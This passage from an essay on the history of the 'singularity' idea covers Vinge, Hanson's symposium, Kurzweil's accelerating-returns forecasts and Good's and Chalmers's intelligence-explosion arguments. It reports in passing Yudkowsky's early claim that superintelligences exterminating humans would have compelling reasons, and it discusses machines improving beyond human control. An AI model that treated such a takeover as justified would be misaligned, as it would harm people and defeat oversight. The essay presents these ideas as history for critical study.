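4. Therefore no human can know what will happen from then on.

Chess gives some support to the idea that you have to match a mind to predict it. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves you predicted. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue can predict all its moves.

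However, this proof is about moves, and people usually care more about results, which can be easier to predict. Suppose an amateur rated 1600 plays a world champion rated 2800. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use for ratings, the amateur's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(1200/400)), or 1/1,001, about one point in a thousand games. A spectator can therefore be nearly certain that the champion will win. But if the spectator can guess the champion's next move half the time, the chance of guessing forty moves in a row is one in 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion.

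Yudkowsky made this point himself in blog posts in October 2008, with Garry Kasparov as the champion, and added a thought experiment. An observer estimates the probability of each of Kasparov's possible moves, and a program picks moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The observer is then as unsure about the program's next move as about Kasparov's, but should still expect the program to lose to him, because it will eventually pick a bad move that the observer thought possible and that Kasparov would have known to avoid. Besides his likely moves, the observer knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is very good at it.

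You can't predict each action of a smarter mind, but you can sometimes predict the outcome of its actions, which is what the argument's conclusion is about. *What is the Singularity?*, a page on the futurist website Transpolitica that shares its title with the institute's, gives another example. If a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, we can predict that the result will be devastating even though nobody can predict when the bomb will go off.

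Chess is an easy case in one respect, because the rules define winning and both players want to win. If nobody knows what a superhuman mind wants, people can predict only that it will probably get it. It might also have a goal that people have no concept of. That possibility is closer to what Vinge had in mind when he compared humans with goldfish, and the chess example doesn't rule it out.

### Hanson's symposium

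The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly. He tried to fix this by focusing on the views of Vinge, the person most associated with the word. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, including Hanson and Yudkowsky, but I. J. Good did not. Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list from 6 to 20 September. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted contributions from eight of the commentators.

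Nick Bostrom found at least three separate ideas in the word "singularity", which he called verticality, superintelligence and unpredictability. Verticality means that technological progress becomes extremely fast, and unpredictability means that people can foresee nothing beyond a certain point, except perhaps what follows from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. He asked what it would mean if superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people had predicted the results fairly well. Either there had been no singularity, or there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature.

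Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, because it created "a mental block". Taken literally, this definition means that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, so nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well. Choosing between two AI designs requires expecting different results from each. If all anyone can say about either design is that anything might happen, ten years of careful safety work offers no better prospects than none.

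This is a good objection, but it leaves one choice open. People who know nothing about the world after the singularity still know something about the world before it, so they might reasonably want to delay the event. The institute did not intend to delay it. In 2004 it still explained its name by the breakdown of prediction, but it was also working on its theory of friendliness, which made sense only if the strong form of unpredictability was false.

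Bostrom himself predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected economics to explain part of their behaviour. He also argued that a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and would be powerful enough to make the world fit those values. So to predict the long-run future, you could start by asking what the people likely to build it would want. This supplies the goal that was missing from the comparison with chess. However, it relies heavily on the creators not making a serious mistake, and Yudkowsky's later verdict on his 1997 proposals suggests that such a mistake is easy to make.

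Anders Sandberg had a similar worry, which both Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick quoted at the symposium. He distinguished three kinds of singularity: an inflexion point in the curve of progress, a prediction horizon, and a "transcension", in which people become something more than human and unknowable. He considered the transcension the most dangerous idea of the three, because people tended to end discussions of it by saying that nobody could predict anything about the world afterwards, much as a believer might say "It is the Will of God". It also made them feel helpless, because the change seemed all-powerful and inevitable.

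Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, questioned what "unpredictable" meant. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was very likely given the evidence. A future is predictable to some extent whenever people have grounds for thinking some outcomes more probable than others. Nielsen expected predictions about a world run by AI to become less reliable without becoming useless. He added that physics and mathematics already rule some things out for any mind. A superintelligence almost certainly can't send signals faster than light, and it can't copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved the second limit only in 1982, from facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so people may well discover more such limits before any superintelligence exists.

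### What a goldfish understands

Hanson also disputed Vinge's analogy with animals. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, and that a smarter goldfish would not necessarily have the same trouble. Humans can use language, logic and a general theory of computation to describe minds very unlike their own. On this view, the big jump in understanding came when humans learned to think in general terms, and no similar jump separates them from superhuman minds. A person might need a long explanation of how a superhuman mind works, but could eventually follow it. Hanson also pointed out that groups of people already understand and manage systems too complex for any single member.

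Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, argued instead that insects understand human behaviour fairly well, judged by what they need to predict. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it avoids large animals as possible threats, which is sensible because some of them catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches thrive alongside people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

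That is only mildly reassuring. Insects adapted to a world with large animals over a very long time, as the ones that behaved wrongly died. People meeting a superhuman mind for the first time would have no such history and would have to rely on the sort of general reasoning that Hanson described. No one has tested the limits of that reasoning.

The criticism surprised Vinge. In his experience, people usually doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, but these commentators mostly accepted that and disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On that view, a superhuman mind might have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, supported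 by extraordinarily good unconscious intuition. Such a mind would be fairly easy to imagine, since people also depend on mental processes they are not aware of.

Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that the creation of superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He repeated that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. When Peter McCluskey, another commentator, suggested renaming the concept "the transcendence", Vinge agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity", and he liked the new name apart from its religious associations.

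Hanson had few objections to the milder wording but questioned the timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that human descendants might become very strange over a billion years, but that Vinge expected comparable changes within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge supported this mainly with another analogy, to natural selection, which tests new designs slowly in the real world. Humans can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster, and computers would run such tests faster still. Hanson replied that growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years without human brains getting any faster, and that much faster computers had not made economies grow much faster.

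Vinge answered that his two claims did not specify what the world would be like afterwards. He enjoyed speculating about it, but his scenarios often conflicted. Hanson then gave up, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and that his dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept. That concept is close to the definition the institute adopted in 2002, which also left out any speed or date. Hanson's complaint was fair in the sense that critics can test very little in such a modest concept.

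Yudkowsky, who was still a teenager, made the boldest comment. He wrote that he could not model the singularity and that asking what life would be like afterwards was the wrong question, but he was confident that its moral value would vastly outweigh humanity's. He added that if superintelligences exterminated people, they would have compelling reasons. These are strong predictions about minds he said he could not model. Unpredictability gives no more reason for hope than for fear, but he expected a good outcome. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with the comment and thought this should make him careful. He noticed that Yudkowsky had presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, a combination he recognised from many successful ideologies, true or not.

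### Planning for a future without it

By 2007 Vinge was using the strong version again. That February he spoke to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages people to think in terms of thousands of years. In his notes for the talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He concluded that long-term thinking would be impractical in such a future, almost by definition, and spent the talk on futures in which the singularity never comes. In a note for people who came across the talk out of context, he said he still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

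The same inference had led Bostrom to reject unpredictability, but Vinge accepted the conclusion. He had not always done so. In his 2003 notes he wrote that foresight might make a difference if superhuman minds took over gradually, in what he called a soft takeoff lasting decades or more than a century. He saw much less hope in a hard takeoff, which would be over in a few hundred hours. In 2005 he recommended public research on enhancing human intelligence, so that researchers could keep up with events and perhaps keep some control over them. That advice assumes people can tell beforehand which ways of reaching the singularity are safer.

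In the talk, Vinge described a scenario in which the singularity fails to happen because people never work out how to write the software. Projects that try to use ever more powerful hardware collapse, so customers stop wanting better hardware and manufacturers stop improving it, even though no physical limit prevents them. He called the early part of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their old-folks' homes asking where the singularity was.

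Vinge had already proposed a half-joking law for this future, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If going from a thousand units of computing power to a million doubles what software can do, doubling it again takes a trillion units. If hardware power doubles every two years, the first doubling of effectiveness takes about twenty years, the second forty and the third eighty. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he admitted that it made little sense until somebody defined the effectiveness of software.

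He sketched three long-term futures without a singularity. In the first, nuclear powers again threaten each other with destruction, and civilisation may not survive. In the second, a smaller population enjoys thousands of years of peace and prosperity. In the third, which he thought much more plausible than the second, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Since nobody knows how bad such falls would be, he wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. In these scenarios, which involve no superhuman minds, he was willing to reason about events fifty thousand years away.

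In his 1998 replies, Vinge also suggested signs of which future people were heading for. If programmers kept building large systems in the traditional way, with every step under their control, he would bet on the failure of software. If the most powerful systems instead came from less predictable methods closer to biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years those systems might be best described in terms of animals. The second sign appeared at about the time he suggested. In 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the strongest AI systems since then have mostly been networks that learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules.

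## The singularity as accelerating technological change

Vinge thought that superhuman minds were the essence of the singularity, but other writers soon used his word mainly for the speed of technological change. An early example is Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which the magazine *Analog* published in April 1989. The passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction credits the idea to Vinge but does not mention superhuman intelligence. It describes a time when technology changes so quickly "that the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us".

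The plot doesn't quite support this definition. As Leveau-Vallier explains in *The Gentle Seduction* (2016), a short note on the story, the heroine encounters computerised headbands, microscopic robots, rejuvenation and immortality one step at a time, and each one worries her until she tries it. Changes that would overwhelm somebody all at once may be bearable when they come gradually, which makes "too fast to keep up with" hard to apply as a test.

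By 1994 the word "singularity" was familiar enough for the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* to joke about an illness whose victims talked excitedly about it and dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete. Three years later, the Australian writer Damien Broderick published *The Spike*, a popular book named after the shape of a steeply rising graph. He expected an unprecedented upheaval around 2050, "or maybe even 2030".

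According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, a character in the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The joke refers to the Rapture, when many American evangelicals expect Christ to lift believers up to heaven. The statistician Cosma Shalizi used the phrase in the title of a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (1999), and Slashdot readers were still using a version of it in 2007.

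The comparison with religion suits Ray Kurzweil's singularity better than the institute's, because the institute's definition contains no promises. Kurzweil expects people to live as long as they want, and intelligence to spread from Earth until the universe "wakes up". Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, compares this forecast with the accounts of the philosopher Hegel and the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, in which past suffering makes sense because of where history is going. But even in Kurzweil's case, the resemblance explains only why people might want to believe the forecast, and whether they should depends on his argument, which is mostly about computers.

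### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil invented a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s. He came to think that most inventions fail because they arrive at the wrong time, so he began to track how quickly electronics and other technologies were improving. He later turned these trends into a general theory, the law of accelerating returns. As Kurzweil (2001) set it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

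1. People use the best methods from one stage of technology to create the next stage, so progress is exponential: it multiplies by a constant factor in each period, instead of adding a constant amount.
2. As a technology becomes better value for money, people invest more in it, so the rate of exponential growth itself increases.
3. Any particular method, which he calls a paradigm, eventually reaches its limits. A new method then replaces it, and growth continues.

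He considers technology a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks has been accelerating in the same way for billions of years.

His best evidence comes from computing. He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his plot curved upwards. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

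This growth began long before Moore's law. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and individual transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth paradigm to follow, most likely three-dimensional circuits built from molecules.

He made a second kind of graph for the whole history of life and technology. For each milestone, such as the first cells, the wheel or the personal computer, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next milestone. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

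From these trends Kurzweil concluded that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, so the first ten years count at twice the original rate, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is only about 14,800. More importantly, he had no unit for a year of progress, so nobody could check either figure.

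### Why 2045

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil 2005) defines the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed", a definition Kurzweil used again for the first summit. He expected human-level AI by 2029, but in *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil 2005) he called it "just the precursor" to the singularity. Machines would still have to redesign themselves, faster and faster, until people with ordinary brains could no longer follow technical progress.

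The date comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from the book. Kurzweil estimated that a computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second to do the work of a human brain, so ten billion brains would equal about 10^26. He thought that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy at least 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers made in a single year would perform at least 10^26 calculations per second, matching all living human brains.

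Kurzweil did not think this would change human life profoundly enough to count as the singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. The computing capacity produced each year would then total 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all human brains, so he chose 2045 as the date of the singularity.

This timetable requires hardware to improve much faster than it was improving when Kurzweil wrote. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes about thirty doublings, so fitting them all between 2031 and 2045 allows only five and a half months for each. At one doubling a year, his figure for 2005, they would take until 2061. Starting from his higher estimate for 2030, 10^19 calculations per second for $1,000, yearly doublings would still take until about 2053. So the date depends heavily on the second step of his law, under which the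 doubling time keeps shrinking.

### The moving knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. The knee is an artifact of plotting an exponential curve on a linear scale, and its position depends on where the graph ends.

Suppose a quantity is 1 at the start of 2000 and doubles every year. On a graph that stops in 2010, the curve climbs to 1,024. The early values are too small to see, and the curve seems to bend roughly where it reaches a tenth of its full height, around September 2006. If you continue the graph to 2020, the curve climbs past a million, everything before 2010 looks flat, and the bend moves to September 2016. On a graph that stops in 2045, the bend is in September 2041. The bend is always about 3.3 doublings from the right-hand edge, because 3.3 doublings multiply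 a quantity by about ten.

People in any year can therefore draw a graph on which the explosion is just beginning. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that the sharply steepening part of the curve began in the early 2020s, nearly two decades after he first saw the knee approaching. A shrinking doubling time does little to fix the knee's date. It makes the line bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale, but if the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as Kurzweil claims, the position of that bend also depends on where the graph ends. A curve that reached infinity on a definite date would mark the same date on any graph, but Kurzweil has always said that the growth rates he describes stay finite.

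A special date therefore has to come from something outside the curve. In Kurzweil's parable, lily pads on a lake double every few days, and the owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water. Seven doublings later, they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. The day the lake fills up is special because the lake has a finite size. That limit also stops the growth, which weakens the parable as an illustration of the power of exponential growth.

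In the prediction for 2045, the equivalent of the lake's size is a billion times all human intelligence. AI Impacts objects that there is no particular reason to choose this number. If a year's production of computers equals all human brains in the early 2030s, that might already transform human life, and so might a thousand times as much a few years later. A billion could serve as an upper limit, since something dramatic should surely have happened by that point, but this would only support predicting a singularity by 2045, rather than in that year.

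The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near", arguing that every point on an exponential curve looks like the brink of an explosion to people standing there. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are not infinite but which outsiders find it difficult to see past. This answers the point about infinity by switching to another meaning of "singularity", the limit on prediction. It doesn't explain why the limit should fall in 2045, and Kurzweil has confidently described what comes afterwards, up to the fate of the universe.

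### Objections to the curves

Critics have often suspected that Kurzweil's milestones speed up because of how he chose them. People remember more about recent centuries and divide them more finely, so almost any list of great events will have its shortest gaps near the end. Kurzweil replied by combining fifteen lists from other people and institutions, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This shows that he did not invent the pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern is real, because all fifteen lists were compiled in modern times and could share the same bias toward recent events.

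*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, posted on the forum LessWrong, makes the same charge about technologies. Kurzweil's second chapter is full of graphs of memory chips, hard drives and internet hosts, but leaves out the many technologies that have not followed his law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil's answer is that the law applies to information technologies, and that everything important will eventually become one. Medicine is a good test of this. By his figures, the cost of reading a person's genome fell by about 99.997% between 2005 and 2024, so the same money buys some 33,000 times as much sequencing, but doctors have not become 33,000 times better at curing people.

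Kurzweil also compares technological progress with a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the temperature and pressure of the whole gas are easy to predict. In the same way, he argues, the overall trend of progress is reliable even though individual projects are uncertain. The comparison leaves out the growing investment behind that trend. Kurzweil points out that computing grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s into an industry with revenues of over a trillion dollars, and he counts this investment as a cause of acceleration. If each improvement requires more research than the last, progress will slow down once spending can no longer rise so quickly.

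His own later figures suggest that something of the kind has happened. In 2009 he said in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since his student days in the 1960s and would do so again in 25 years, which would require a doubling every ten months. In the 2024 book he gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, and says that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. Yearly doubling over eighteen years would have produced a factor of 262,000. Growth was still exponential and very fast, but the doubling time had lengthened, although the law predicted that it would shrink.

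The best-known objection came from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" with Mark Greaves in 2011. They argued that faster hardware is useless without the right software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen saw three ways to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. He thought none of them would produce human-level AI by 2045. Brain science in particular faces what he and Greaves called a "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their example of a bird. A complete diagram of its anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because you would also have to know how the parts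 work together.

Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen cited only his 2001 essay and did not seem to have read the book. The book argued that brain scanners were doubling in resolution every year and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. Kurzweil often cited the Human Genome Project, which critics expected to take a century because biochemists had spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome. If the amount read doubles every year, going from one ten-thousandth to the whole genome takes just over thirteen years.

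But understanding a brain, unlike reading a genome, isn't a task of known size, so Allen and Greaves had the stronger argument about neuroscience. They were wrong about what it meant for AI. Engineers took the third route and trained artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without finding out how the brain works or, mostly, how the finished networks work. Kurzweil had also expected the software to come largely from studying the brain. In 2024 he called the ability to solve problems without understanding them one of the great advantages of neural networks.

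### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil has claimed an accuracy of 86% for 147 of his predictions, according to Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*. He marked them himself. The forecasts he published in 2005 have done less well than that, although the most important one has held up:

| Forecast from 2005 | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10^16 calculations per second | Around 2010 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
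| $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second | 2020 | A leading graphics card of 2020 gave about 2.4 × 10^13 per $1,000 in ordinary arithmetic |
| Medicine overcomes most major diseases and greatly slows ageing | 2010s | It has done neither |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole human brain | Mid-2020s | They do not, though they finished a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024 |
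| Cheap tabletop machines make almost any product, molecule by molecule | 2020s | No such machine exists |
| A computer passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Language models have fooled judges in five-minute chats since 2025, but Kurzweil has a bet on a much harder version |

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 once looked reckless, but now looks slightly cautious, if anything. A 2018 survey of AI experts gave a date of around 2060, and the forecast on the website Metaculus moved to 2029 only in May 2022. Today's best systems write complex software largely by themselves and have solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

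He deserves a lot of credit for this, because he has given the same date since 1999. His reasons were less accurate. Cheap computing arrived more slowly than he expected, and AI companies made up the difference by spending billions of dollars on hardware. The wrong forecasts in the table mostly concern bodies, brains and factories, where faster computers help less than he assumed. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a blogger's review of his record from Letters from Prometheus, observes that few trends stay as intense for twenty years, so his predictions get worse the further ahead he looks.

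That is a problem for his prediction of a singularity in 2045, which he has also kept. In a 2024 interview published by the NZ Herald, he pointed to a graph of the computing power a dollar had bought over 85 years and said it showed why the singularity was only twenty years away. But if the doubling time stays at sixteen months, and the graphics card in the table is a fair starting point, $1,000 will not buy 10^26 calculations per second until the 2070s. Machines that do AI research might speed up progress enormously, in which case the singularity could come well before 2045 and the graph would not be a reliable guide to the date either.

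The date stayed the same, but the description of the event changed somewhat. The 2024 book defines the singularity as the point at which people merge with AI by connecting the outer layer of the brain to artificial neurons in the cloud, extending their minds "many millions-fold". In the earlier statement reported by Recurrent Ventures, the gain was a billionfold. The new definition puts less weight on the pace of change and more on intelligence, which brings it closer to the institute's definition.

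### Two uses of one word

The two definitions still describe different events. Kurzweil expects that an AI able to pass the Turing test will already be far better than the best humans in most fields, and that people in the 2030s will add thousands of times the capacity of their own brains. Either would be a singularity by the institute's definition, years before 2045. Ordinary human researchers could satisfy Kurzweil's 2005 definition without any smarter-than-human mind if they changed the world quickly and deeply enough.

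Critics say that progress can't accelerate forever because people would be unable to keep up. Kurzweil agrees that ordinary researchers couldn't sustain the acceleration, but he expects machine intelligence to take over and allow the trend to continue. Yudkowsky, in contrast, criticized forecasters who extended Moore's law to 2099 because he thought smarter minds would break the trend.

Kurzweil's usage reached a much wider public, partly through Singularity University. He founded it in 2008 with Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who runs prize competitions for new technology, and it opened the following year at a NASA site in Silicon Valley. It sold short courses to executives and ran a summer programme in which students planned companies that might help a billion people, but it wasn't accredited and gave no degrees. It taught AI as one of several "exponential technologies", along with robotics,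 biotechnology, energy, medicine and 3D printing.

Some of these, such as solar panels, had been getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, while others were just new. A manager could spend a week at Singularity University learning how sensors and 3D printers might disrupt his industry without hearing any argument about what happens when somebody builds a smarter-than-human mind.

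## The intelligence explosion as an argument

The argument missing from those courses is about twenty years older than Vinge's use of "singularity". It comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. Turing had predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012), but he was describing machines that learn. Good added the idea that machines would also build their own successors.

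### Good's passage

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that later writers quote. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
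4. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition establishes only the first round of improvement. Suppose people have designed an ultraintelligent machine. Because it is far better than they are at designing machines, it can design one better than anything they could have designed, including itself. Good wrote that the rest of the sequence would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to think that the second machine, though better than the first, could produce a third that is better by a worthwhile amount.

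The argument has a gap even in the first round, because Good compared the machine with any one person, and designing a computer takes many people. A machine might surpass every individual engineer and still be worse at designing computers than the thousands of engineers and suppliers who built it. Running many copies could close this gap, if the machine's owners had enough computers.

The condition about docility applies only to the last step of the argument. A machine that ignored its makers could set off the same explosion, but people could not then leave further invention to it. The condition is also somewhat circular, since a machine's advice about how to control it is useful only if the machine is already fairly docile. Good had been more direct in 1959, when he wrote that the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the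 machines "the aim of serving human beings".

Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the condition in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many writers leave it out, including Yudkowsky in his main paper on the subject. These writers also tend to leave out the first sentence of Good's paper, where Good claimed that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yudkowsky held much the same view when he founded the institute.

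Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but he expected the machine to consist of vast artificial neural circuitry with many parts working in parallel, which fairly describes today's strongest systems.

### How many improvements each improvement causes

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's strong claim, published in 2007 on the blog of what is now MIRI, instead made the explosion conditional on each improvement triggering, on average, more than one other of similar size.

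Call that average r. One improvement leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on, so the total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and onwards. If r is less than 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) and stops there. At 0.5, the original improvement and everything that follows from it add up to 2. At 0.9 they add up to 10. At 1 or above, the total has no limit:

| Follow-on improvements per improvement | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Limit |
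|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 63.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | None |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | About 152,000 | None |

The Slashdot reader's fizzling loop, with each gain half as large as the one before, belongs in the top row.

Somebody inside the process would have trouble telling the rows apart at first. After ten rounds, a loop that averages 0.9 follow-on improvements per improvement, and will soon die out, has produced more than a third as many improvements as a loop that averages 1.1 and on average never stops. Chance also matters. If the number of follow-on improvements follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.1, a chain that starts from a single improvement has about an 82% chance of dying out. With twenty independent starting points, the chance that every chain dies out falls to about 2%.

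The argument does not establish how long each round of self-improvement takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explained the difference between growth per round and growth over time using the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes. It had grown by a factor of about 16,000 when the team stopped it after 28 minutes.

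The reaction grew this slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, released only as the products of fission decayed. Without them the average would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second and finished its fourteen doublings in 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky added that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but the same arithmetic applies to self-improvement. Improvement continues if the average is above 1, but whether people would have decades or minutes to react depends on the generation time, which is how long one cycle of improvement takes.

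### Chalmers's version

Philosophers mostly ignored all this until one of them spoke at the institute's 2009 summit. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, then restated Good's argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which he called AI+.
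3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

He used "soon" to mean within decades, and he allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive. He put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, which now looks too cautious.

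Chalmers expected human-level AI because evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. Alternatively, they could copy a brain in a computer, since the brain is a kind of machine. To get from there to AI+, or AI more intelligent than humans, he relied on what he called extendible methods, which are easy to improve in ways that yield more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't clearly extendible either, since a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original. A learning algorithm is extendible because programmers can improve it or train it for longer.

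Creating AI+ would already be a singularity by the institute's 2007 definition. Chalmers used "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, so by his usage a world that reached AI+ but went no further would not have had a singularity.

The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on what David Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer, however many generations follow.

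Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubted that they would stop the process. He wrote that the fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This example shows that a small advantage can have large effects, but it is weak evidence that designers can keep producing minds better than their own, because the computers Turing designed were far less intelligent than he was.

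In 2012, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in a second paper called *The Singularity*. By his count, four of the commentators wholeheartedly expected a singularity and seven wholeheartedly rejected the idea. One of the sceptics, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, pointed out that a series of ever smaller increases may reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions ruled this out, because each machine in the sequence had to be better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but it moves the problem to the premise that there will always be a next machine, and Chalmers agreed that one could attack that premise. He wrote that the whole case might depend on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 had concentrated on it.

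He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is one who surpasses all existing teachers. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain limits how much training can achieve. The best reason to think AI is different is that its designers may be able to change the brain as well as the lessons. Still, the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish the conclusion.

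### What might stop it

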